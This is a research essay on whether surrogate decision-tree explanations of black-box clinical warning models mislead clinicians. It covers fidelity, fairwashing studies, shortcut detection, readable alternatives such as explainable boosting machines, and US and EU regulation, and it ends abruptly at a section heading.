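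Most of these findings come from invented cases, questionnaires and interviews. Live warning systems also log which alerts staff acted on and which they overrode. The great advantage of these logs is that they record decisions that affected real patients. Their main weakness is that a low or high override rate means little by itself.

A hospital has to link each override to what happened next to see whether staff can tell good alerts from bad ones. Suppose a ward gets 1,000 alerts in a year, patients deteriorate after 140 of them, and staff override 600. If staff overrode 84 of the 140 and 516 of the other 860, they overrode 60% of each group and weren't telling good alerts from bad ones. If they overrode 30 of the 140 (21%) and 570 of the 860 (66%), they were telling them apart fairly well. Even with linked records, the comparison is imperfect, because some patients may have stayed well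 as a result of a visit.

The log may also fail to show whether doctors trust or follow the model. A doctor can dismiss a message on the phone and still go to see the patient, or acknowledge it because the procedure requires it and do nothing more. The rise in agreed checks after CHARTwatch alerts, for example, doesn't show that staff trusted the model more, because reminders of the procedure could have produced the same rise.

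It is even harder to learn about explanations from such a log. If staff on the imaginary ward told good alerts from bad ones, they may have done so by looking at the patients rather than by reading the explanations. Comparing alerts whose explanations were opened with those whose explanations weren't doesn't solve this. In CONCERN, clinicians have to click on the coloured circle to see the explanation, and they presumably click more when the colour surprises or worries them. Override rates for those patients would have been different even if the explanations had no effect.

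Staff at a hospital with a surrogate tree would probably override more alerts when the tree disagrees with the black box, but not necessarily because of the tree. The two models are most likely to disagree about patients close to the warning threshold, who tend to look less ill, so staff would override many of those alerts even without seeing the tree. To find out what the tree adds, the hospital would have to hide it for a random half of the alerts and check whether staff still overrode more of them when the two models disagreed.

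## How can a simple explanation give false confidence in a complex model?

An explanation gives false confidence when it makes a model look more sensible, or better understood, than it is. A surrogate with low fidelity can do this, but so can one that matches almost all of the black box's predictions, because people who read a surrogate tree see which features it uses and assume that the black box uses them too.

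### A feature that goes missing

A small decision tree has to leave out most of what a black-box model uses, and it can easily omit a feature that matters a lot for only a few patients.

Suppose a ward's neural network lowers the estimated risk of anyone who needs an interpreter, because staff moved fewer of these patients to intensive care in the past. Thirty patients in 1,000 need an interpreter, and six of them get no warning as a result. A simple decision tree that imitates the network but ignores language can still agree with it about the other 994 patients. A committee that reads the tree would see breathing rate, oxygen and blood pressure, but no sign that the network treats some patients worse because of their language.

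A tree can also use a stand-in for the missing feature, such as extra oxygen in place of breathing rate. *How do I fool you?* includes a proof that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it matches the model perfectly. The proof needs only two features that always have the same value, one used by the model and the other by the explanation.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how people respond to such explanations, though for bail decisions rather than medical ones. Their 41 participants were law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail. The model predicted for judges which defendants would probably flee or commit a new crime if released. It used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, which students had picked in a survey as the most relevant facts. Each participant saw either the model's own rules, which the researchers had kept readable for this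 purpose, or one of three sets of rules that imitated the model. Participants then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Match with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

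Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between one person in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. All three imitations matched the model on at least 97% of test cases, so nobody could have detected the problem from a fidelity score. The researchers had told participants that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but this doesn't seem to have made them cautious.

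The researchers chose these rules to mislead people, and an ordinary surrogate won't always leave out the objectionable features. The participants' decision was also more like a purchasing committee's than a doctor's response to a single warning. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a reader who can ask questions is harder to mislead than one who gets a single page.

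### Making an unfair model look fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to using explanations to create a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading such explanations can be, using data on incomes, bank marketing, reoffending and credit card debt, none of it medical. One of their measures of unfairness was the difference between two groups in how often a model gave a certain prediction.

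The resulting explanations were less than half as unfair as the models they described, yet they still matched more than 90% of the model's predictions on three of the datasets and more than 81% on the reoffending data. Their fidelity was only slightly lower than that of explanations produced without regard to fairness. It was also about as high for people whose records had not been used to produce the explanation. An auditor therefore can't rely on a low fidelity score to reveal a misleading explanation.

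Suppose a ward has 500 men and 500 women who are equally ill. The network flags 40 of the men and 20 of the women, while the surrogate tree flags 30 of each. The two could disagree about as few as ten men and ten women, in which case the tree would match the network for 98% of patients, a fidelity of 98%. Anyone who read only the tree would wrongly conclude that the network treats the sexes equally.

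The uneven fidelity that Balagopalan and colleagues found in ordinary surrogates can hide a bias without anyone intending it. In this case, an auditor can easily find the gap between men and women by counting the network's own warnings for each group, without using an explanation.

### A good reason for a bad prediction

A surrogate may give a medically sensible reason for a prediction that the black box made for a bad reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a real hip fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner. To extend the example hypothetically, suppose someone had built a surrogate tree for this model from patients' ages and recent falls. If older patients who had fallen mostly went to one scanner, the tree might match the model's predictions well. A doctor who read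 "over 80, recent fall" would see two excellent reasons to suspect a fracture, although neither had influenced the model's prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal this sort of fault. They trained networks to judge the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays and the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. In some of the training data they planted an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). For example, they put the tag on every hand in the "before puberty" class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the class it had marked in training more than 85% of the time, so they knew which networks relied on the cue.

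Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the faulty network used it. On the hand X-rays, maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag (1 would be identical). But they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 when a sound network ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network relied on it. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

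A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that in this situation heat maps don't reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and sound networks did differ noticeably, but an engineer with a faulty network usually has no sound one to compare it with.

In another part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. Without that warning, people who saw any of three kinds of explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, while people who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for the method that tests how much a chosen concept, such as a tag, affects the model, and stayed at 3 for the other two.

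The explanations therefore made people somewhat less keen on the faulty model, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The danger is that a team will look at the explanations, find nothing alarming and treat the model as checked. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody knew to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test surrogate trees, although one of their methods did its calculations on a simpler model trained to copy the network. A tree built from hospital records has an advantage over a heat map because it names its features, which is why a physician noticed the odd branch in Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree. But if the tree had used a plausible-looking proxy for those diagnoses, the branch wouldn't have seemed odd.

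### When the tree covers patients that the network misses

A surrogate can misrepresent a model's predictions for very few patients, yet those may be the patients who most need a warning. Suppose a tree classifies everyone with a very low white blood cell count as high risk. The network does the same, except when the patient's temperature is normal. This exception is dangerous because patients on chemotherapy can have a serious infection without a fever. If it applies to five patients in 1,000, it lowers the tree's fidelity by only half a percentage point.

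A doctor who has read this invented tree will believe that the network monitors her chemotherapy patients. When it gives no warning for one of them, she may take that as good news. She would have been safer knowing nothing about how the network works, because she would have had no reason to think it covered this patient.

In a real example, Wu and colleagues' sepsis trees matched the complex model least closely on death in hospital, where a mistake would matter most. The trees were tested on stored records, so they didn't affect anyone's care.

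### When checking stops

Even an accurate explanation can do harm if people stop checking the model once they feel they understand it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see how it weighed its inputs than when it was a black box. The experiment was outside medicine, and its explanation was entirely faithful because the model itself was readable. A surrogate could presumably make people less careful in the same way, and it might also misrepresent the model.

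Distrust may not protect clinicians much either. In research that Ghassemi described in the same talk, medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions just as much as advice from a person.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends these explanations but also summarises other findings that worry critics. In one experiment, people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no real information as when given genuine ones. In another, explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained networks.

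A whole hospital can also stop checking. For example, a purchasing committee might recognise sound medicine in a surrogate tree and decide to skip a trial run on the hospital's own patients. If the network relies on a shortcut such as scanner type, that trial would probably have exposed it. DeGrave, a researcher quoted in CLP Magazine, says that a model built on shortcuts will often work only in the hospital where it was developed, and that its failure elsewhere can point doctors to the wrong diagnosis.

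A doctor may make a similar mistake with one patient by reading an explanation of the score as an explanation of the illness. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that explanations in this field generally concern how a model works, not how the world works. Suppose the tree shows low potassium as the reason for a warning. The doctor prescribes potassium, the next blood test is normal and the score drops below the threshold. If the potassium was low because of drugs the patient was taking for heart failure, the heart is no better than before. The score fell only because the potassium reading changed, and the doctor no longer has a warning to prompt her to check on the patient again.

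### The case against explanations in health care

Babic and colleagues argue that explanations of black-box models offer doctors less than they seem to and carry risks of their own. They say that doctors gain only "ersatz understanding" and that people tend to fit explanations into a story that matches what they already believe. They point to the many treatments that doctors once used with confidence and later found to be useless or harmful.

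Babic and colleagues also raise objections about stability and blame. A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels of an image, can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. This would normally lower a doctor's trust, but only if she saw both explanations. Many people also expect explanations to help investigators find out what went wrong after a mistake. Babic and colleagues think explanations may instead hinder the investigation, because an investigator who reads the surrogate is examining a model that didn't make the decision.

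Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask how a system performs in the hands of its users, and require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier systems. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they trust the people who examined the evidence. Babic and colleagues suggest treating medical AI in much the same way. They accept explanations as a source of ideas for researchers who want to improve a model and will test those ideas.

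Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes their argument that a heat map shows which part of a lung image mattered to the model but not what about that part mattered. The doctor has to work that out herself, and she will probably assume that the model noticed whatever she did. In their view, hospitals should rely on rigorous testing in many different populations, which must show that patients do better and that no marginalised group does disproportionately badly.

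Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, agree with Rudin that a completely faithful surrogate would leave no black box to explain. They conclude that any surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a little too strong for a surrogate tree's outputs, since a hospital can measure how often they match the network's. But even when the outputs match, the tree's reasons may differ from the network's, as the bail experiment showed.

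### The replies

The most practical reply is that an imperfect explanation can still expose a fault in the model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before spending money on a trial, and that clinicians could report odd reasons they see for individual patients. The critics accept much of this. In her talk, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit models, and the diabetes tree is a good example of such an audit. The two sides disagree mainly about showing an explanation to a doctor who must decide about one patient and cannot test the explanation.

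Cinà and colleagues also reply that the gap in heat maps hardly exists for hospital records. A pixel means nothing by itself, but body mass index and blood glucose do, so a clinician who learns that they drove a prediction can judge whether it makes sense. She might also reject a prediction because the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. This is a fair point in favour of trees, which state both the feature and the threshold. But a clinician can understand an explanation that mentions glucose without knowing whether the network used it.

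Other replies start from the fact that clinicians already work with incomplete explanations. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. Opponents of requiring it often point to drugs such as paracetamol and metformin, which doctors prescribe although nobody fully understands how they work. One answer in the literature is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she considered, whereas a doctor who relies on a black box doesn't know which facts the model used.

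The comparison with drugs supports using a well-tested black-box model without any explanation, but not showing doctors a doubtful explanation. Drugs whose mechanism is unknown don't usually come with a false account of how they work.

Hatherley and colleagues offer a better comparison, to human experts. The reasons a senior colleague gives for a judgement often don't match the process that produced it, and may be biased or overconfident, yet doctors rely on them all the time. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that scientists have found ways to use experts' insight while keeping their biases in check, and could do the same with explanations of models.

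However, Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in a footnote. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget when he is really worried about his own role. Lack of money is still a good reason to reject it, but anyone who believes him will wrongly expect him to approve it once the money is available. A decision tree that doesn't faithfully represent the model's reasoning has the same defect. The reasons it gives may justify the current warning but mislead the doctor about when the model will issue another.

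Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can help. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a model's heat maps than with its predictions alone, and were better at overruling it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. These results contradict the critics' strongest claim, that an approximate explanation can teach people nothing about a model, but they don't show that people can tell when an explanation is misleading.

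Holm compares explanations to the ideal gas law, which is false in detail but still helps people understand real gases. Physicists know roughly when the law becomes inaccurate, such as at high pressures, and Holm accepts that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of such well-tested scientific models. Clinicians given a tree and a single fidelity score have no comparable list of the conditions under which the tree fails.

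Holm defends explanations for the patient's sake. If a system recommends removing both breasts, a woman deciding whether to agree will want to know why it ranks that above the alternatives, and "the system is very accurate" is a poor answer. That seems right, but it makes an unfaithful explanation more serious, because she might agree to major surgery for a reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

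### Has a misleading explanation harmed a patient?

Babic and colleagues argue that explanations could endanger patients, but neither they nor Holm describes a patient who was harmed because a clinician believed a misleading explanation. The evidence that Hatherley and colleagues collect from the critics consists of experiments and arguments. The warning about models that fail in a new hospital is also about what could happen, and it concerns the model's shortcuts more than any explanation of them.

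Experiments have shown that explanations can lead people into error, but they have not shown this for surrogate trees. Written reasons misled members of the public in Xu and colleagues' study, and badly matched heat maps misled doctors and medical students in Kayser and colleagues' study. The law students and the people who judged the dog-breed model made no decisions about patients.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that explanations are safe. Tree surrogates can hardly have harmed many patients if hospitals rarely use them. But some clinical practices already use heat maps for quality checks on software that reads chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The same article describes a study in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. Staff who use heat maps for quality checks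 would need to know whether a map that misses the disease is a bad explanation or accurately shows that the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

Harm of this kind would also be hard to recognise. Suppose a patient deteriorates and dies after a doctor overrides a warning because the tree beside it showed extra paperwork as the reason for it. The hospital's investigators would need a record of what the doctor saw on the screen. They would also have to run the same version of the network on the same data to find out whether paperwork had really raised the score, and judge whether the doctor would have gone to the bedside after seeing the warning alone. If the hospital had kept only the score and the override, the investigators would probably conclude that the patient died because the doctor ignored an alarm.

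## Should a hospital use the surrogate, a readable model or the black box alone?

A hospital that makes predictions from ordinary patient records should probably start with a readable model trained on patients' outcomes, and switch only if another model predicts clearly better for its own patients. Several comparisons suggest that the readable model will be almost as accurate as the black box, though there is more reason to use a black box when the data are images or raw signals.

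### The case for each arrangement

If the surrogate makes the predictions, its fidelity to the network no longer matters. A doctor who sees extra paperwork on the patient's path through the tree knows that it raised the score, because no other model is involved. The tree can also learn from patients whose outcomes nobody recorded, since the network can estimate their risk. However, it learns the network's mistakes too. A surrogate used this way is just another readable model, so the hospital should compare it with a tree trained directly on outcomes and keep whichever predicts better for patients not used to train either one.

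Rudin would use a readable model instead of a black box. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, many models usually have about the same accuracy, and at least one of them is often simple enough to read. She also thinks that people who can read a model notice errors in the data and fix them, so later versions improve. Blackman and Veerapen quote a summary of her view that many powerful-looking networks score well because of overfitting. On this view, a simpler model should lose less accuracy at another hospital.

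In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for choosing a more accurate black box over a readable model. He argues that doctors know too little about the causes of disease to insist on understanding them, and that rigorous testing is often a better guide than theory. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is readable will miss more ill patients or treat more healthy ones, which London counts as a risk to patients' health.

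Critics reply that test results carry over to new places less well for models than for drugs. In an example that Blackman and Veerapen quote, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but couldn't grade many of the images taken in a Thai hospital with poor lighting. This is a good reason to test a model again in each hospital, but a weak reason to demand explanations, because a heat map or a decision tree wouldn't have shown the lighting problem beforehand.

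Adding a surrogate to the black box makes most sense when the black box predicts clearly better than any readable model and staff still want some idea of how it works. The hospital would measure the surrogate's fidelity on its own patients and tell staff whenever the surrogate and the black box disagreed. Auditors could use a surrogate tree to look for faults in the black box, as Bastani and colleagues did with their diabetes forest, but they couldn't repair those faults by editing the tree. Removing a bad branch would hide the fault without changing any warnings, whereas the same edit to a tree that makes the predictions would change who gets a warning.

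### What does a readable model cost in accuracy?

Blackman and Veerapen argue that a demand for explainability can never improve accuracy and may reduce it. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can at most match the best algorithm overall. This is true of the best possible algorithms, but a hospital chooses between a few particular models trained on limited data. A simple model may even be more accurate in that case, because it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The argument also doesn't show whether any loss of accuracy would be large or too small to measure.

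On hospital records, a readable model is often nearly as accurate as a black box. In Tanna and colleagues' comparison, for example, plain logistic regression did nearly as well as the large pretrained networks.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) compared models in more detail in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They used records of 15,589 intensive care stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany. The models predicted which patients would return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. This happened after 5.7% of the stays.

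Their readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the values:

log-odds of return = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each x is a measurement, and each f is the curve that turns it into a score. The program learns the curves with boosted trees, but a person can view each one as a graph. Suppose the starting value is −2.8, or a risk of 5.7%. If a patient's age adds 0.3 and a breathing tube in place just before discharge adds 0.7, the total is −1.8 and the risk is 14%. If the physicians delete the curve for the tube, the risk falls to 8%.

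The table compares this model with two black boxes (gradient boosting and a recurrent network), a logistic regression and an established severity score. It gives the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of a model's warnings are correct. Guessing would score about 0.06 on this second measure.

| Model | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
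| Explainable boosting machine, 67 curves | 0.680 | 0.119 |
| Gradient boosting, 1,423 features | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Recurrent network | 0.594 | 0.095 |
| Logistic regression, 130 features | 0.587 | 0.092 |
| Severity score (SAPS II) | 0.607 | 0.084 |

The readable model did about as well as gradient boosting, and the differences between them were smaller than the variation between training runs. Logistic regression, which is also readable, did clearly worse than both. Hegselmann and colleagues then retrained the two leading models on records from a Boston hospital, where the readable model had an AUC of 0.760 and gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.772.

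None of the models predicted returns well in Münster. When the readable model caught half of the patients who came back or died, only about 11% of its warnings were right. Since 5.7% of all patients came back or died, the model would flag roughly 260 of every 1,000 patients to catch 28 or 29. Differences between the models may be hard to see on a task this difficult, and could appear if the data contained more information.

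Making the model short enough to inspect may also have worsened its performance. A version with all 1,423 curves scored 0.151 on the precision-recall measure, the highest of any model on the Münster records, although its AUC was only 0.652. Each curve was readable, but there were too many for anyone to read them all.

A larger gap would change the choice. Suppose that, with the same number of warnings, a black box would catch 12 of every 20 patients who deteriorate and a readable model would catch 9. If the hospital found the same gap in its own recent patients, London's argument would be hard to reject, because choosing the readable model would mean missing three more of every 20 patients who deteriorate.

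### Four hours with 85 curves

Before choosing the final model, Hegselmann and colleagues had two senior physicians and the model's developer inspect a version with 85 curves, 80 based on single measurements and five on pairs. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per curve. The team had agreed in advance to look for four problems: unfair differences in care, artefacts of how the hospital recorded its data, contradictions of medical knowledge, and curves whose effect nobody could interpret.

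The team found at least one problem in 33 curves and removed 18. Five of these concerned a blood clotting test. The hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied. The program had ranked the five curves for pairs of measurements, such as age combined with changes in the blood's acid-base balance, as the most important parts of the model. The team also removed all five of those because nobody could work out what they meant for patients.

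Hegselmann and colleagues report that the inspection improved performance, but the gain seems to have come from removing the pairs. Adding the pairs had lowered the AUC from 0.681 to 0.646, and after the inspection it was 0.680. Removing the other 13 curves therefore made almost no difference to the AUC. Removing them was still worthwhile if they contained rules that would have failed on future patients, as with the clotting test.

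The inspection also had weaknesses that a surrogate tree would share. Team members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and to assume that the program had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret. Fifteen curves with known problems stayed in the model, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have made different choices about which curves to keep. The automatic selection of curves may also have dropped measurements that the physicians needed to see to spot a fault.

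People can still make up plausible stories about a readable model. But the Münster team inspected the model that would make the predictions, and could delete what it didn't trust. The team didn't test whether the inspection made other clinicians trust the model more, or whether patients would do better.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the best-known example of people finding a fault by reading a model. They trained the same general type of model on records of pneumonia patients. In the model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma in the records had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care.

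A hospital that used these predictions to decide who could safely go home might have discharged patients who needed that care. Because asthma had its own term in the model, doctors could see the problem and engineers could correct it. A neural network trained on the same records could easily have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

London, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, replies that the model made no error. It estimated the chance of death under the care patients usually received, and asthma patients did have a lower risk under that care. He argues that with fuller data on treatments, even a simple program would learn that asthma is very dangerous without intensive care.

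London is right about the prediction, but the example shows a limit of validation. The asthma rule would have looked accurate in a test on stored records, because the asthma patients in those records would also have survived more often. A trial in which the model changed patients' care could have exposed the danger, but perhaps only after some patients were harmed. London's remedy also depends on someone realising that treatment has distorted the prediction, which is easier if they can see the asthma term.

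A surrogate tree would have been a less reliable safeguard, because a small tree could easily have left asthma out. Even with a fully readable model, doctors can catch only the faults that look wrong to them. If intensive care had made asthma seem mildly dangerous instead of protective, they might well have approved the asthma term.

### Images, notes and waveforms

A readable model needs inputs that are meaningful on their own. Hegselmann and colleagues' model couldn't take a series of measurements, so they converted each series into 15 summary features, such as the median, the lowest value and the trend over different periods. They left out clinical notes because their quality varied too much. The summaries were enough for their data, since the recurrent network that used the series directly did worse.

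This may not be true of a heart tracing or a chest X-ray, where the important information can be a shape that nobody has reduced to a short list of numbers. Hegselmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to data with a small or moderate number of features. A decision tree that split on the brightness of single pixels would be short enough to print, but a radiologist couldn't learn anything from it.

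One compromise is to have a network identify findings in an X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs, and a readable model combine them into a risk estimate. A doctor could then check each finding against the image. But the network that finds the fluid is still a black box and needs the same testing as any other. A surrogate tree has the same problem, because its splits also need named features.

With images, then, the realistic choice is usually between a well-tested black box alone and one with heat maps or written reasons. Free text is an intermediate case, because a readable model can use whether a word or diagnosis appears in a note but will miss much of what depends on context.

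### Must clinicians have reasons?

Blackman and Veerapen sorted the arguments in the 34 publications they reviewed into nine themes and concluded that none of them shows that explanations are necessary, as long as a clinician makes the decision. They did find a convincing case against black boxes that make decisions on their own.

The arguments about responsibility are the most relevant to a ward doctor. Some authors say a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a black box's has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Others say she couldn't defend herself in court, whether or not she followed the model. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a court should ask whether she decided reasonably given everything she knew, since good decisions can have bad outcomes. The model's output is only one piece of evidence, and the model's test results are a reason to take that output seriously.

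They compare black boxes to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors routinely use them and depart from them when they don't suit a patient. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because guidelines state the conditions under which they apply. A doctor can see that a recommendation is for adults with normal kidneys and that her patient doesn't fit that description. With a black box, she may not know which conditions matter.

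Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a clinician who has other information can weigh the black box's recommendation against it without an explanation, and that a clinician who has none couldn't judge an explanation anyway.

The warning caused by extra paperwork falls between these two cases. The doctor knows that the nurses wrote more notes for an unrelated reason, but this helps her only if she also knows that the model counts notes. An explanation is useful here because it connects what she knows to what the model did. If the explanation is not faithful to the model, though, it may lead her to ignore a good warning that she would otherwise have acted on.

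Their conclusion also depends on clinicians weighing the model's advice. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and use it to question whether explanations help. But the same evidence suggests that having a clinician make the final decision is too weak a safeguard to support their argument. It is fair to conclude that a hospital can use a model responsibly without reasons for its predictions, but it doesn't follow that a black box is safe because a doctor can overrule it.

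### What US rules ask

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets a 2016 law on software that advises clinicians. If such software meets four conditions, it is not a medical device and FDA does not oversee it. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision rather than direct it. It must also let the clinician "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions can still be legal, but FDA regulates it as a device.

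FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the last condition, however good its explanations are, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. Its examples of devices include a sepsis alarm and a program that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration and alert a clinician. A program that predicts cardiovascular events at some future time may avoid regulation, but it would be a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

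FDA would therefore still regulate the imaginary ward's warning system if the hospital used a surrogate or a readable model. Borderline cases are less clear because, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

Explanations could matter more for slower decisions, such as planning care after discharge. For these, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and on which patients. It also recommends showing them relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data, and says it helps to understand how the software's logic applied to that patient.

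One of FDA's examples is close to a black box without an explanation. The software uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the review condition because clinicians don't learn exactly which information it uses, can't tell whether its test results apply to their patients, and can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

A surrogate could fill only the last of these gaps, and only if it were faithful. The guidance doesn't mention surrogates or set a minimum fidelity, so a developer might satisfy its wording with an unfaithful one. That wouldn't serve the rule's purpose, because a clinician who reads an unfaithful surrogate isn't reviewing the basis of the recommendation. A readable model avoids this problem because its variables are the ones that produced the recommendation. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet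 the legal condition in other ways.

### What EU rules ask

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

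These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes amendments to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices.

They may never apply in their present form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects that very few of the Act's provisions would then cover them. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised a similar plan in Parliament because the devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk duties. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the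 political agreement of May 2026 kept the devices in the high-risk group, but that the argument would continue in the reform of EU medical device law.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

Data protection law already applies, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor or patient can demand the reasons for a particular prediction. Blackman and Veerapen found that authors disagree, partly because the clearest mention of such a right is in a non-binding introductory passage of the regulation. They read European fundamental rights as ruling out black boxes that make clinical decisions by themselves, but not those that advise a clinician.

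Even if Articles 13 and 14 come to cover hospital models, neither requires a surrogate, though one could help staff interpret a score. A surrogate tree that misdescribes the network would work against the aims of both articles, because staff would misread the output and might miss a good reason to override it. Figures on how many deteriorating patients the model misses, and how many of its warnings are false, would probably help staff understand its limits better than a surrogate would.

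## What could make clinicians' reliance follow a model's reliability?

A hospital can tell clinicians more about when a model is likely to be right, or change what they see and in what order. Researchers have tried several such measures, though often on people who weren't clinicians. Most changed how much people followed the advice overall, but did less to help them tell right advice from wrong.

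### Comparing the two models for each patient

Whenever the network issues a warning, the software can easily check whether the surrogate tree gives the same answer for that patient. If it doesn't, the software can hide the tree's explanation or mark it as unreliable.

In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the network and the tree disagree about 30. The check would catch the 25 warnings that the tree doesn't reproduce. Only the tree flags the other five patients, so no warning goes out and there is no explanation to hide. The doctors would get 35 warnings with an explanation and 25 without.

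The check misses cases where the tree and the network agree for different reasons. On the two wards with identical screens, both models put patient F's risk at 72%, but the second ward's network relies on how often nurses write notes. The software could detect this by lowering the breathing rate in F's record and running both models again, since only the tree's estimate would fall. This takes no staff time, but the result is unreliable if the altered record is unrealistic.

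No published study seems to have tested how doctors respond to such a check. They ought to ignore a marked explanation and treat the warning like any other, but they might decide that the warning itself is false. If 4 of the 25 patients deteriorate, a ward that overrode all 25 warnings would reject four correct ones. Staff might also stop noticing the mark, because it would appear on 25 of every 60 warnings. The check would add no alerts unless the hospital also sent one for the five patients whom only the tree flags.

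Doctors could also make the opposite mistake and treat the tree's agreement with the network as a second opinion. The tree learned from the network, so it will usually repeat the network's errors. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in general, gave people a second opinion on an AI's recommendation. In most versions, they accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. When the second opinion supposedly came from another AI that mostly agreed with the first, they did not accept wrong advice significantly less often. A surrogate that agrees with its network about 97% of patients is much like that second AI.

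### When the model holds back

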